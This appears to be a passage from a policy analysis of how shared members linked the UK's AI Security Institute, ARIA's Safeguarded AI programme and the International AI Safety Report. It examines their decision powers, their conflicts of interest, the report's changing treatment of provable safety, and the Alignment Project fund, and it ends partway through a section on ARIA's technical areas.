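Clifford and Bengio together connect six of the ten possible pairs among AISI's advisory board, ARIA's board, Safeguarded AI, the 2023 summit and the safety report. Clifford served on AISI's advisory board, on ARIA's board and at the summit, which connects three pairs. Bengio served on AISI's advisory board, in Safeguarded AI and on the report, which connects the other three.

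Two of the other four pairs are linked without a shared member. Safeguarded AI is an ARIA programme, so ARIA's board oversees it, and the countries at the summit agreed to the report themselves. The remaining pairs are the summit and Safeguarded AI, and ARIA's board and the report. Wheeler works for ARIA but does not sit on its board, so she does not link the board to the report.

The total of six out of ten counts every post either man ever held, whether or not he held them at the same time. If a link counts only while the same person holds both posts, the number is smaller and the system looks less tightly connected.

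| Date | Clifford's links | Bengio's links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2023 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 November 2023 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| May 2024 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 September 2024 | 1 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| 1 December 2026 | 0 | 0, 1 or 3 | 0, 1 or 3 |

In October 2023 Clifford accounted for all the links, because Bengio's only role was his seat on the advisory board. The total reached four on 2 November, when the UK commissioned the report, and fell to two the next day because Clifford's summit role had ended. His link between ARIA and the summit had lasted about three months, and his link between AISI's board and the summit about eight weeks. His link between AISI's board and ARIA lasted at least 17 months.

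Bengio's number of links in September 2024 is uncertain. He was chairing the report and advising Safeguarded AI, which makes one link. He was probably also still on AISI's board, which would make three. By December 2026, Clifford had left ARIA and had no links left. Bengio had one link then if he still held two of his three roles, and three if he held all of them. There were never more than four links at once.

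AISI's advisory board is the only one of the five bodies on which both Clifford and Bengio served, and four of the six links run through it. The other two are Clifford's brief link between ARIA and the summit and Bengio's link between Safeguarded AI and the report. On the board, ARIA's chair could also talk directly to the report's chair. How much these links could have achieved therefore depends heavily on how often the board met and whether anyone at AISI had to listen to it.

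## What each role allowed its holder to decide

### AISI's advisory board

Neither AISI nor the Taskforce before it appears to have published terms of reference, minutes or meeting dates for its advisory board. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), Hogarth named the members and explained why he wanted them. Frontier AI raised questions of national security, so he put AI researchers together with senior security officials. He also added a GP, Helen Stokes-Lampard, who could speak about the use of AI in front-line services. He did not mention any decision the board could take.

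The board almost certainly could not spend money. The permanent secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), its most senior civil servant, was responsible for the Taskforce's spending. DSIT also describes Clifford as a *direct ministerial appointee*, someone a minister picks for a short advisory job, usually without an open competition. Under the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments*, such appointees can advise, but departments may not give them executive authority, and a senior civil servant holds the budget. The edition cited here dates from October 2025, two years after Clifford joined the board, so the rules he worked under may have differed.

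Under the guidance, departments should also publish the terms of reference for every direct appointment. DSIT published them when Clifford led the review of AI and the economy. Under the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities Action Plan terms of reference*, he reported to the Secretary of State and worked with officials to identify conflicts of interest. DSIT does not seem to have published terms of reference for his seat on AISI's board.

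Other government AI panels have been more open than AISI's board. The Government Digital Service, then part of DSIT, published the *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* terms of reference (2025) eight months before the panel first met, and later published summary minutes of that meeting (2026). The director of GCHQ sat on AISI's board, which might have given the board more reason for secrecy, but even the Ministry of Defence publishes the terms, membership and minutes of its AI ethics panel. The Ministry states that the panel has no power to make decisions.

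Without such records, outsiders cannot tell whether Clifford and Bengio ever attended the same meeting, whether the board discussed ARIA, or whether AISI changed a plan because of the board's advice. Clifford's title is also uncertain. In one document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls him both a member of the advisory board and vice-chair of the Institute, which would make him Hogarth's deputy. ARIA listed him as vice-chair of the "External Advisory Board", which matches the Taskforce's original announcement and is probably correct. AISI's records are open to freedom of information requests, so someone could still request any minutes the board kept.

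### Who decides what ARIA funds

Clifford had more authority at ARIA. The chair leads the board, sets its priorities and normally handles its communications with the Secretary of State. According to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26*, the board agrees the annual plan and how much risk the agency should take, although the executive team writes the plan and its budget. At the end of March 2026 Clifford was one of twelve board members. He attended all of the board's regular meetings, four a year, in the two financial years to that date.

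The chief executive should follow the board's directions except in very unusual circumstances. If the board asked for something that would breach her duty to look after public money, she would have to refuse and tell the department, and the Secretary of State could then order her to go ahead. A minister appointed the first chief executive, Gur, but the framework agreement between DSIT and ARIA gives the chair the power to appoint his successors, so Clifford presumably chose Fisher. ARIA's latest annual report says the Secretary of State appoints the chief executive, but this may be a drafting error, since the previous year's report said so only of the "founding" one.

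It is less clear who approves a whole programme. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) records that ARIA approved seven in its first two years, worth £471 million together, but does not specify whether the board or the chief executive approved them. The board discussed programmes and their budgets at its meetings, so Clifford had a chance to influence them, but people outside ARIA cannot tell who approved the £59 million for Safeguarded AI.

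The procedure for choosing individual projects is public. ARIA (2024) described it in these steps:

1. Applicants send a concept paper of up to three pages. The programme director and at least one outside reviewer assess it, and the director recommends which applicants to encourage.
2. Those who go on to write a full proposal have it read by the programme director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA. The experts give scores, but none of them can accept or reject a proposal.
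3. The programme director meets the reviewers, then puts together a set of projects and defends it at a formal selection meeting.
4. The chief executive gives final approval.

The programme director therefore chooses the projects, and the chief executive can stop them. Once work starts, a director can cut projects and move the money elsewhere at short notice. Directors can also award smaller "seed" grants outside their main programmes, according to ARIA's *How we're working*.

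The chair has no part in this procedure, so Clifford could not have used it to pick a Safeguarded AI project that would help AISI. He could, however, have suggested one to the chief executive he worked with.

The scientific director has no part in it either. ARIA appointed Bengio to provide scientific and strategic advice and mentioned no decisions for him to make. He may have reviewed proposals, but reviewers cannot pass or fail them. He had a Turing Award and had helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes the programme's approach. His advice may therefore have had more influence than his formal position suggests, but Dalrymple, as programme director, could still ignore it.

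ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025) listed Dalrymple in July 2025 as an unpaid adviser to AISI, and ARIA's January 2026 register still did. He was not one of the advisory board's first members and may never have sat on it, but the adviser role makes him a shared member. He linked the same two organisations as Bengio, but unlike Bengio he could direct Safeguarded AI's funding.

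He was also running the programme in November 2025, when ARIA announced a change of direction. The timing doesn't show that AISI was involved in the change, and it is not known what he advised the Institute about or how often. His role is still a better place to look for coordination than Bengio's, because he could act on what he heard.

ARIA's rules would have limited what Dalrymple could do for AISI in return. A programme director with a real or apparent conflict of interest cannot see the proposal concerned, and another director takes over its evaluation. If AISI had applied for a Safeguarded AI grant, he would probably have had to stand aside. The rule applies to choosing between applicants, so it would not have stopped him from redesigning the programme after talking to AISI's researchers.

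ARIA and AISI could also exchange information through officials. DSIT's director general for science, innovation and growth observed two of the ARIA board's four meetings in 2024–25 and three of the four in 2025–26, when AISI was also part of DSIT. ARIA's framework agreement lets it make agreements with other public bodies as it sees fit. The two organisations therefore did not need a shared chair or adviser to work together.

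### The powers of the safety report's chair

Bengio could decide much more as chair of the International AI Safety Report than at ARIA. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair had the final say on the report's scope, authors and wording, and appointed the senior advisers. Bengio also chaired an advisory panel, nominated by governments, which commented on drafts and had to meet at least twice for each report.

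If a panel member commented that a draft was too optimistic about mathematical proofs of safety, the secretariat would collect the comment, and Bengio and the secretariat would try to get the panel to agree. If they failed, Bengio would decide what the report said. The panel member could then ask for a footnote or appendix recording the disagreement, but could not block publication.

AISI's staff had a good deal of access to Bengio as chair, because the secretariat had to meet him regularly and advise him on all his duties, which covered the scope and wording. The rules specifically mention advice on choosing the writers and making the text suitable for policymakers. He could reject this advice, but he would have heard it whether or not he sat on AISI's advisory board.

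Nicole Wheeler, who worked on the 2026 edition of the report, also linked it to ARIA, where she directed a programme on collective decision-making rather than Safeguarded AI. Her place in the writing group may have depended on Bengio, who appointed the writers under the 2024 rules. But those rules covered only the interim report and the first full edition, and the government was supposed to review them before any further report, so they may not have applied in the same form to the 2026 edition.

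As chair, Bengio had authority only over the report. He had no research budget to distribute, and the rules barred the report from making policy recommendations. He could give an idea more attention, but a funder would have to decide independently to act on it.

### Clifford's declared interests

Clifford's 2025 declaration is the most detailed public account of how the government managed a shared member's interests, and it includes his terms as the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser. The UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) describes the job as advising ministers on growing the AI sector and getting people to use the technology, and acting as an ambassador to leading AI companies. The post was unpaid, and he reported to the Prime Minister and the DSIT Secretary of State.

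He had direct investments in about 40 companies, several of them in AI. DSIT's conditions covered any business that worked mainly on AI, AI safety tools, digital skills or computing infrastructure. While he was adviser, Clifford could not:

- make new investments in these businesses
- take part in decisions about buying or selling stakes in them
- change the size of his existing holdings without the permanent secretary's written agreement
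- take part in any public procurement decision.

Clifford also had to keep out of all investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, the firm he co-founded, until ten weeks after his appointment ended. He agreed that the firm would not invest in AI companies he had advised or coached since becoming adviser.

DSIT was stricter about Clifford's shares in Faculty, an AI company. He had to make reasonable efforts to sell them as soon as he could, for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement, so that he could not profit if his appointment raised their value. He had sold them all by 24 February 2025, six weeks after he started.

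More general recusal rules applied to every subject. Clifford had to leave any discussion in which he had a financial interest, and stay out of any in which a non-financial interest might suggest a danger of bias.

These conditions on private investments were strict, but outsiders had trouble checking how DSIT had applied such rules before. The department first published a declaration for Clifford on 10 October 2024, the day it answered a freedom of information request for one. By then he had been on AISI's board for about a year and had finished leading the Action Plan review. In its *Response* (2024), DSIT said that it had no count of the conflicts it had identified for the review, but that the permanent secretary had agreed measures to manage them.

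The published lists did not always match. ARIA's October 2024 register listed Clifford as a member of Hakluyt Capital's advisory committee, but DSIT's February 2025 declaration does not mention the role. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* described Hakluyt Capital as a £40 million fund focused on AI, and reported that he joined its advisory board in June 2024 and was still on it while writing the Action Plan. He may have told the department privately or left by February, but anyone who read only DSIT's list would have missed the connection.

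### Could Clifford's public roles conflict?

In clause 14 of the adviser's terms, DSIT said it did not expect his roles at ARIA and AISI to conflict with the new post. If he thought a conflict might arise, he was to tell the permanent secretary.

DSIT had some grounds for this. All three posts were in the public sector, so he had no shares in ARIA or AISI that might rise in value. The government also wanted the posts to serve compatible aims, and DSIT could reasonably prefer an adviser who already understood the public bodies he would be discussing.

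But conflicting public duties can still impair someone's judgement, even if they own no shares in the company involved. Suppose AISI had found a dangerous fault in a company's latest model while Clifford was trying to persuade the same company to expand in Britain. As an ambassador for the AI industry, he would have had a reason to play the fault down, but as an adviser to AISI he should have wanted the company to fix it, even if that delayed the expansion.

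His position at ARIA raised a different problem, because the Secretary of State he advised also paid ARIA's grant and met him at least twice a year, as its chair, to discuss its performance. Part of his job as adviser was to suggest how Britain could strengthen its own AI capability. If he had recommended spending more on AI research, ARIA might have received some of the money. A minister would have had reason to get a second opinion, even if the recommendation was good.

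Clause 14 also covers only conflicts between the adviser post and each of the other two posts, not conflicts between ARIA and AISI. If AISI had assessed a verification tool funded by Safeguarded AI and found that it did not work, one of AISI's senior advisers would have been the chair of ARIA, the agency responsible for the tool.

ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) defines conflicts broadly enough to include all of these cases. It covers any secondary interest, financial or otherwise, that could impair someone's judgement in a role, as well as anything a reasonable observer could perceive as a conflict. The policy applies to anybody working with ARIA, so Bengio should have declared his posts at AISI and on the safety report. However, ARIA's public register does not cover scientific directors, and outsiders cannot see whether he did.

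Recusal would deal with most of these conflicts, but it would also remove much of the benefit of having a shared member. Clifford's knowledge of ARIA would be most useful to AISI when the two bodies were discussing a joint project or the same piece of research, but he would also have the most reason to leave those discussions. DSIT did not expect a conflict, which left him free to take part. This made coordination easier, but it relied on him to notice when his duties had diverged.

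Confidentiality might have restricted him more than recusal did. His terms barred him from sharing confidential information from the adviser post with any individual he was coaching or advising. DSIT probably meant entrepreneurs, but a literal reading of the rule could have covered AISI's officials, whom he also advised.

DSIT therefore seems right about private gain in clause 14, but not concerned enough about divided duties. There is no public evidence that any of these conflicts arose. The dispute in 2026 was about his job at a private company, Anthropic.

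### Which roles carried decisions

| Person | Role | Could decide | Could only advise on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Chair of ARIA | Who became chief executive; the board's priorities; the annual plan, with the rest of the board | Which projects to fund |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of AISI's advisory board | Nothing, as far as is known | AISI's work |
| Matt Clifford | Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | Nothing, as far as is known | Government policy on AI and growth |
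| David Dalrymple | Programme director, Safeguarded AI | Which projects to put forward, cut or expand | Final approval of projects |
| David Dalrymple | Adviser to AISI | Nothing, as far as is known | Unknown |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair of the safety report | Its scope, writers and wording | Nothing within the report |
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientific director, Safeguarded AI | Nothing, as far as is known | The programme's science and strategy |
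| Yoshua Bengio | Member of AISI's advisory board | Nothing, as far as is known | AISI's work |

Clifford's role at the 2023 summit is harder to classify. Under the later guidance, representing the government in public is an acceptable reason for a direct appointment, but how much freedom a representative has in negotiations depends on their instructions.

None of the three men is known to have had decision-making power in more than one of the bodies. Any coordination through them would have required someone to act in one body on what he had learned in another, or to persuade a colleague to act. Clifford could take what he learned at AISI to ARIA's board, but he could change AISI only if Hogarth or its officials agreed. Bengio could use what he learned at AISI or ARIA in the safety report, within the limits of the scientific evidence, but he could only advise AISI and Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple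 could change what Safeguarded AI funded, subject to the chief executive's approval, so his unpaid role at AISI offered the most direct route to a change in research funding.

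## What the International AI Safety Report says about provable safety

As chair, Bengio had the final say on the wording of the International AI Safety Report. If advising Safeguarded AI influenced how he used that power, the influence would most likely appear in the report's passages on proving AI systems safe, the programme's founding idea. The report's editions allow a rough comparison of those passages before and after his appointment. The interim edition came out in May 2024, about three months before ARIA made him the programme's scientific director. The first full edition was completed in December 2024, about four months after his appointment, and the second followed in February 2026.

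### The passages in three editions

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition, discusses provable safety mainly in a passage of about 120 words, in a section on training more trustworthy models. It says it might be possible to design AI systems that reach a quantified level of safety. A mathematical guarantee could then hold even in situations unlike those in which developers had trained and tested the system. But the report concludes that useful, provable guarantees were "not possible" with the general-purpose AI of the time.

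This passage cited only *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, which Bengio had co-written. The paper was cited at least four more times elsewhere in the interim edition. One of those citations is in a passage about checking a neural network's output instead of trying to understand its internal workings. In another, the writers suggested that a network might write explanations for a separate checker to verify, though nobody knew how to do this efficiently. They also wrote that a proof could in theory protect a model against every possible attack. Developers usually train models on examples of attacks, which leaves the models exposed to new kinds.

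The interim edition also said that computer scientists could not guarantee that a general-purpose system would never do a particular thing, let alone that it would never do any harm. It compared AI with nuclear power, where regulators can require operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. It warned that many concerns about AI, such as bias and misinformation, might be impossible to quantify in this way.

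The first full edition, which the UK government published in January 2025, expanded the main passage to about 300 words. It described the three components of guaranteed safe AI: the specification, the world model and the verifier. It also listed two further advantages of the approach. The approach would use logical and probabilistic reasoning from clearly defined pieces of knowledge, making its conclusions easier for people to understand and check. It could also produce AI that advances science without acting on its own, which would be easier to control.

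The International AI Safety Report's conclusion was a little more hopeful than that of its interim edition, which had called useful guarantees for general-purpose AI impossible with existing methods. The later report said they had "yet to be demonstrated". It cited two works in the passage, the guaranteed safe AI paper and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), and Bengio co-authored both. It stated as fact that the approach's conclusions were more trustworthy than those of traditional AI systems, but cited no independent assessment of the approach.

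The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report was more cautious in the parts a busy official would probably read first. It described provably safe approaches as still theoretical in the summary that opens the section, and added in a list of evidence gaps that nobody had a practical technique for obtaining even approximate guarantees.

The February 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, gave provable safety only about 65 words, in a section on technical safeguards. It left out the three components and the idea of AI for science, and raised three objections: proofs assumed that people would use a system in the context in which it was tested, researchers had not tried the proofs against many types of attacker, and they could not yet apply them to large models. The report also said that experts disagreed considerably about the promise of formal verification.

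A table in the same edition groups verification with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Bengio and colleagues judged that current methods of both kinds were rarely competitive in practice, but the study they cited tested interpretability methods, so it is weak evidence about mathematical proofs.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report had counted it as an advantage that a guarantee might hold outside the conditions of training and testing. The first objection almost reverses this, and Dalrymple and colleagues make the same objection to ordinary testing. The advantage and the objection can both be real, as in the vaccine store example, where the proof covered untested situations but not an open door. Even so, the report's emphasis had shifted from what proofs might achieve to how they might fail.

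| Edition | Bengio's role at Safeguarded AI | Length of main passage | Conclusion about general-purpose AI | Works cited in the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Not yet appointed | About 120 words | Useful guarantees not possible with current methods | The guaranteed safe AI paper |
| January 2025 | Scientific director | About 300 words | Useful guarantees not yet demonstrated | The guaranteed safe AI paper and another paper co-written by Bengio |
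| February 2026 | Unknown | About 65 words | Proofs cannot yet be scaled to large models; experts disagree about their promise | The guaranteed safe AI paper and two other works |

### Did Bengio's ARIA role change the text?

The main passage and the section around it, "Training more trustworthy models", both became about two and a half times as long after Bengio joined Safeguarded AI. The section grew from about four pages in the interim edition to about ten in the January 2025 edition. The passage's extra length is therefore poor evidence that ARIA had any influence.

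The new content is more suggestive because it describes a verifier that checks whether an action the AI might take would lead to a bad outcome. This resembles the gatekeeper that ARIA planned to build and wanted Bengio to help test. But Bengio was also pursuing his own similar ideas. As its title suggests, his "Bayesian oracle" paper was about preventing another AI system from causing harm, and one of LawZero's research aims was later to develop AI that helps science without acting on its own.

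In the paper behind the programme, Dalrymple and colleagues require a mathematical safety specification, whereas the January 2025 edition allows one in ordinary language in some cases. That would make specifications much easier to write, but a person or AI system would then have to interpret the words before a verifier could use them. Bengio may have shaped the passage around his own research. But ARIA had appointed him partly to do research of this kind, so the text alone doesn't show how much the passage reflects the agency's influence rather than his existing interests.

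He held these views before ARIA appointed him. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* came out in May 2024, the same month as the interim edition. The interim edition undertook to cite only high-quality sources, and one of its criteria was influence in the scientific community. A paper that new could hardly have had much influence yet. Sources may not have had to meet every criterion, and the interim edition acknowledged that some had not been peer reviewed. Still, Dalrymple and colleagues call *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* a position paper, meaning that it argues for an approach without claiming to have shown that it works.

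The paper probably got so much attention because the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and two of his senior advisers had helped write it. If so, Bengio's views influenced the report, but he could have had this influence without a post at ARIA.

Dalrymple was one of those two senior advisers. The contributor lists of both the interim and January 2025 editions give his affiliation as ARIA, where he was running Safeguarded AI. He therefore linked the programme to the report as well as to AISI before Bengio joined it. This weakens the comparison somewhat, because the interim edition shows how the writers treated provable safety before Bengio's appointment, but not how they would have treated it without an adviser from Safeguarded AI.

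The January 2025 edition also cited work by the programme's staff outside its discussion of provable safety. A passage on letting outsiders audit AI models without leaking them cited a report by Dalrymple, Ammann and two others on guarantees built into computer hardware. The citation links to Bengio's personal website.

Dalrymple was no longer on the list of senior advisers by October 2025, when the UK government published an update on AI capabilities and risks, and he was not on the February 2026 list either. The passage became shorter and more critical after Dalrymple left, which fits his departure better than it fits Bengio's appointment. But senior advisers only review drafts, and the 2026 edition also had new lead writers, a narrower scope and about 70 fewer pages before its conclusion.

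That edition is hard to explain if Bengio was using the report to promote Safeguarded AI. He still had ultimate responsibility for the text and may still have been advising the programme, yet the passage was cut by more than three quarters and became much less optimistic. ARIA had announced a change of direction three months earlier, so he may have had less reason to promote the original plan. A simpler explanation is that the writers and reviewers had a large say in the text and Bengio let them exercise it.

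The Singapore Consensus of 2025, which no UK body commissioned, also covers provable safety. It sets out priorities for AI safety research, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as the work of AI scientists from several countries. It gives quantitative verification its own subsection and cites Dalrymple, but it too states that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the most advanced systems. Research priorities naturally include methods that do not work yet, so the extra space does not mean more confidence in the idea.

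The Consensus is not an independent check on the safety report, because Bengio helped to write the Consensus too, as did Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper. But it makes ARIA's role look less necessary, because a fairly small community of experts could get the idea into international documents by writing several of them, whether or not one of its members advised a British research programme.

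### The paper's authors and its likely critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has seventeen authors. Three of them, Bengio, Dalrymple and Russell, were among the 75 experts who contributed to the interim edition and the 96 who contributed to the January 2025 edition. Bengio and Russell also contributed to the 2026 edition. None of the seventeen was in the writing group for any of the three editions. The count understates their influence because Bengio was the chair.

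Some of the other contributors had reasons to be sceptical of provable safety. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser to all three editions, and Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group for the two full ones. In 2024 they jointly argued that safety is not a property of an AI model, since the same output can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks for it and why. For example, an email asking someone to reset a password may come from an IT department or a thief.

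This is a strong objection to certifying a model in isolation. Dalrymple and colleagues could reply that their guarantees also depend on a model of the world. But to cover this kind of misuse, the world model would have to include people's intentions, which are very hard to describe mathematically.

No government's nominee to the advisory panel formally objected to what the interim edition said about provable safety. Panel members could have their disagreements printed at the end, and only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did so. He found the tone too negative and wanted more on AI's effects on society and human rights. The other members may have agreed with the passage on guarantees, or may have thought that, at 120 words, it was too minor to dispute.

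The contributor lists also show a link between ARIA's board and the report that did not involve Clifford or Bengio. Angela McLean, who sat on the board as Government Chief Scientific Adviser, was the UK's member of the interim edition's advisory panel. Chris Johnson had replaced her by January 2025. Nicole Wheeler started writing for the report before her connection with ARIA began. The January 2025 edition lists her under the University of Birmingham, so ARIA is unlikely to be why she joined the writing group.

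### What the report disclosed about interests

The UK government's procedures for the report called for transparency about contributors' interests. The contributor lists give affiliations, but Bengio's never include ARIA. The omission matters most in the January 2025 edition, which lists him under the Université de Montréal and Mila, because ARIA had made him scientific director more than five months earlier. By February 2026 he may already have left the programme.

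None of the three lists mentions Bengio's seat on AISI's advisory board either. He certainly held it when the interim edition came out, when AISI was also hosting the secretariat. In his foreword to that edition, he wrote that it had been important to him that the government agreed to the scientists' complete independence. He could advise AISI and still be independent of it, but readers had a reasonable interest in knowing about the role.

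There are innocent explanations. People usually list their employers as their affiliations, and Bengio's role at ARIA was advisory. ARIA had also announced his appointment on its website, so it was not secret. It was not unusual for the report to cite its contributors' own papers, and an expert report would be much worse if it had to leave them out. The January 2025 edition, for example, cites a paper led by Stephen Casper, one of its writers, to show the limits of training AI on human feedback.

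But the lists could include more than a current employer. Notes in the interim edition explain that Paul Christiano contributed before he joined the US AI Safety Institute, and Pascale Fung before she joined Meta. The secretariat evidently thought readers should know about some changes of role, and it could have added a similar note about ARIA in January 2025.

The people running the report seem to have thought of conflicts of interest mainly as a problem with companies. Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the interim edition for this reason. All three editions use asterisks to mark references that come from AI companies, but they do not mark references by the report's own contributors. The concern about industry was sensible, because a company can profit from a favourable report in a way that a public agency cannot. It did not cover a scientist's stake in the success of his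 own ideas, which ARIA's policy would count as an interest even if he earned nothing from it.

The omission probably misled few people about whether provable safety worked, since the writers were clear that it did not work yet. It mattered more for their claim that the approach produces more trustworthy conclusions than traditional AI. A reader who knew that the chair had co-written both cited papers and was advising a programme based on the same idea might have wanted a second opinion on that claim.

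## What joint funding and programme decisions show

On 30 July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend, with ARIA among its backers. The fund is the two bodies' clearest joint undertaking. A few months later ARIA began to redirect Safeguarded AI, starting with work that Bengio had joined the programme to advise on. Spending is better evidence of coordination than a report's wording, because money spent on one project can't be spent on another, but a joint fund doesn't show who brought the funders together.

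### How the Alignment Project chose its projects

The fund launched with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors were to put venture capital into companies working on alignment. ARIA was one of nine outside backers, along with Canada's AI safety institute, the AI company Anthropic, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research.

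The AI Security Institute (AISI) set out a two-stage selection process in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Applicants first sent a short outline, with no more than 500 words on the problem and how they would solve it. AISI gave each applicant it shortlisted a "research sponsor", who spent four weeks helping to improve the proposal. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the full application, and each of the fund's backers could also score it against their own criteria. AISI did not say in the guidance who would make the final decision.

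In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it had shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and funded 60. The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About one in eight applications was shortlisted, and about six in ten of those won a grant.

By then the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute had also joined, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The £27 million averages about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects.

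### What ARIA contributed

ARIA has appeared on the lists of backers since the launch, but none of the announcements gives the size of its contribution. AISI describes all the backers as funders, including Amazon, whose announced contribution was computing credits. The description therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that ARIA contributed money.

Backers also had different amounts of influence. OpenAI joined after experts had vetted the proposals, and it stated that its money did not affect the selection process and only increased the number of projects the fund could support. ARIA was a backer before the first application arrived, and AISI's guidance allowed it to score the full applications. There is no public record of whether it did.

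If ARIA contributed money, the two bodies coordinated, because AISI's fund could then pay for research it could not otherwise have afforded. Each £1 million would have covered about two more projects at the average grant size. If ARIA only allowed its name to be used, AISI gained some credibility with applicants and other funders, but the fund would have supported the same research.

Nora Ammann, then Safeguarded AI's technical specialist, supplied ARIA's statement for the government's press release on the launch. She was particularly excited about opportunities to work together on mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced AI, which she said would complement Safeguarded AI. This suggests that she had thought about how the fund and the programme might fit together.

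Little seems to have come of it in public. Ten months later, Ammann wrote a new thesis for Safeguarded AI, the document in which ARIA sets out the programme's aims, and mentioned neither the Alignment Project nor AISI. Yet one of the open questions in the thesis was whether alignment methods would keep working as AI systems became more capable, which is the kind of problem the Alignment Project exists to fund research on.

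Clifford, Dalrymple and Bengio had all held roles at both ARIA and AISI, and any of them could have suggested that ARIA join the fund. But UKRI joined on the same day, and none of the three is known to have held a role there. In the same press release, Charlotte Deane, who runs UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council, described the partnership as a way to coordinate its efforts with AISI's.

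AISI was also recruiting partners as far away as Canada and later Australia. ARIA was an obvious candidate because it had a £59 million AI safety programme and the same sponsoring department as AISI. A shared member may have made the first conversation easier, but AISI would probably have approached ARIA without one.

AISI could also have become interested in mathematical guarantees without ARIA. In statements published by AISI, two of the fund's other expert advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praised the fund's search for provable guarantees of alignment. Ammann's thesis for Safeguarded AI recommends a paper Goldwasser co-wrote on AI models that prove their own answers correct. The fund and the programme thus drew on some of the same researchers. One would expect this overlap in an epistemic community even if their managers had never spoken.

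The government had promised a second round of grants for summer 2026. By August, AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). AISI gave no reason. Clifford was still chairing ARIA at the time, so his resignation cannot explain the pause. The government had moved AISI to the Cabinet Office the month before, which may have disrupted its plans, but this is a guess.

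### The grant to LawZero

One of the fund's first 60 grants went to LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded. Bengio was also one of the fund's expert advisers.

LawZero is developing a system it calls Scientist AI. According to the AI Security Institute, part of the system tracks where information on the web comes from and how far to trust it. If a company's website describes its product as harmless, for example, the system should learn that the company makes this claim, not that the product is harmless. Another component proposes hypotheses and a third checks them. These two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to pursue as few aims of its own as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone.

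Safeguarded AI also relies on a checker to make up for an AI system that nobody fully trusts, but its checker verifies mathematical proofs, which a small program can do mechanically. A checker that reads ordinary language has to judge whether an argument is convincing, and may judge wrongly. AISI and ARIA were therefore funding related ideas that would give different degrees of certainty.

AISI did not give the size of LawZero's grant in its announcement. First-round grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so LawZero's was probably no more than 4 per cent of the fund.

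Published descriptions of the advisers' role differ. At the launch, the government said that AISI led the project and the advisers guided it, but in February 2026 it said that the advisory board led the project. On the fund's website, AISI says that the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. In its guidance to applicants, AISI listed expert advisers among the project's supporters but assigned scoring to the panel and the funders. Bengio therefore probably did not score applications as part of his advisory role, but this is not certain because AISI did not name the panel's members in the guidance or the announcement.

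An adviser can also help an applicant without scoring proposals, because someone who has discussed a fund's research priorities with its managers knows better than most people how to write a successful one. AISI opened applications on launch day, with its priorities already on its website, so any advice Bengio gave on the first round's priorities probably came earlier. There is no public evidence that he shaped them to suit LawZero.

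AISI did not say in the announcement whether Bengio had recused himself from decisions about the grant. Its guidance to applicants contains no rule on conflicts of interest, though AISI may have had one elsewhere. ARIA included its recusal rule in a June 2025 call for proposals.

In a February announcement, AISI identified Bengio as LawZero's founder but did not mention that he advised the fund. In another that month, the government listed him as an adviser, with his posts at the Université de Montréal and Mila, but left out LawZero. Readers would have had to compare the two announcements to notice the conflict of interest, which one more sentence in either would have made clear.

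None of this shows that AISI favoured LawZero. Few people are experts in alignment, so a fund that refused to support its advisers' organisations would lose good applicants or good advisers. LawZero had a specific proposal and a Turing Award winner as its founder, so it might have done well in any competition. The reviewers' scores would be better evidence of favouritism than the founder's identity. Anyone can request the scores and any record of a recusal under the Freedom of Information Act, although AISI might be entitled to withhold the reviewers' comments.

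If Bengio's reputation helped LawZero get the grant, that is closer to shared credibility than to coordination. Either way, the grant does not connect AISI with ARIA, because LawZero is not part of ARIA and the money came from AISI's fund.

### Why ARIA cancelled its machine-learning plan

ARIA divides Safeguarded AI into numbered "technical areas" and renumbered them in May 2026. "TA2" now refers to different work than it did when Bengio joined the programme to advise on it.

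| Label | Before May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TA1 | Scaffolding: mathematical tools for describing systems and checking proofs | Tooling: a broader set of these tools |
| TA2 | Machine learning: AI systems trained to use the tools | Applications, starting with cybersecurity |
| TA3 | Applications, mainly in systems that control physical equipment | No longer in use |

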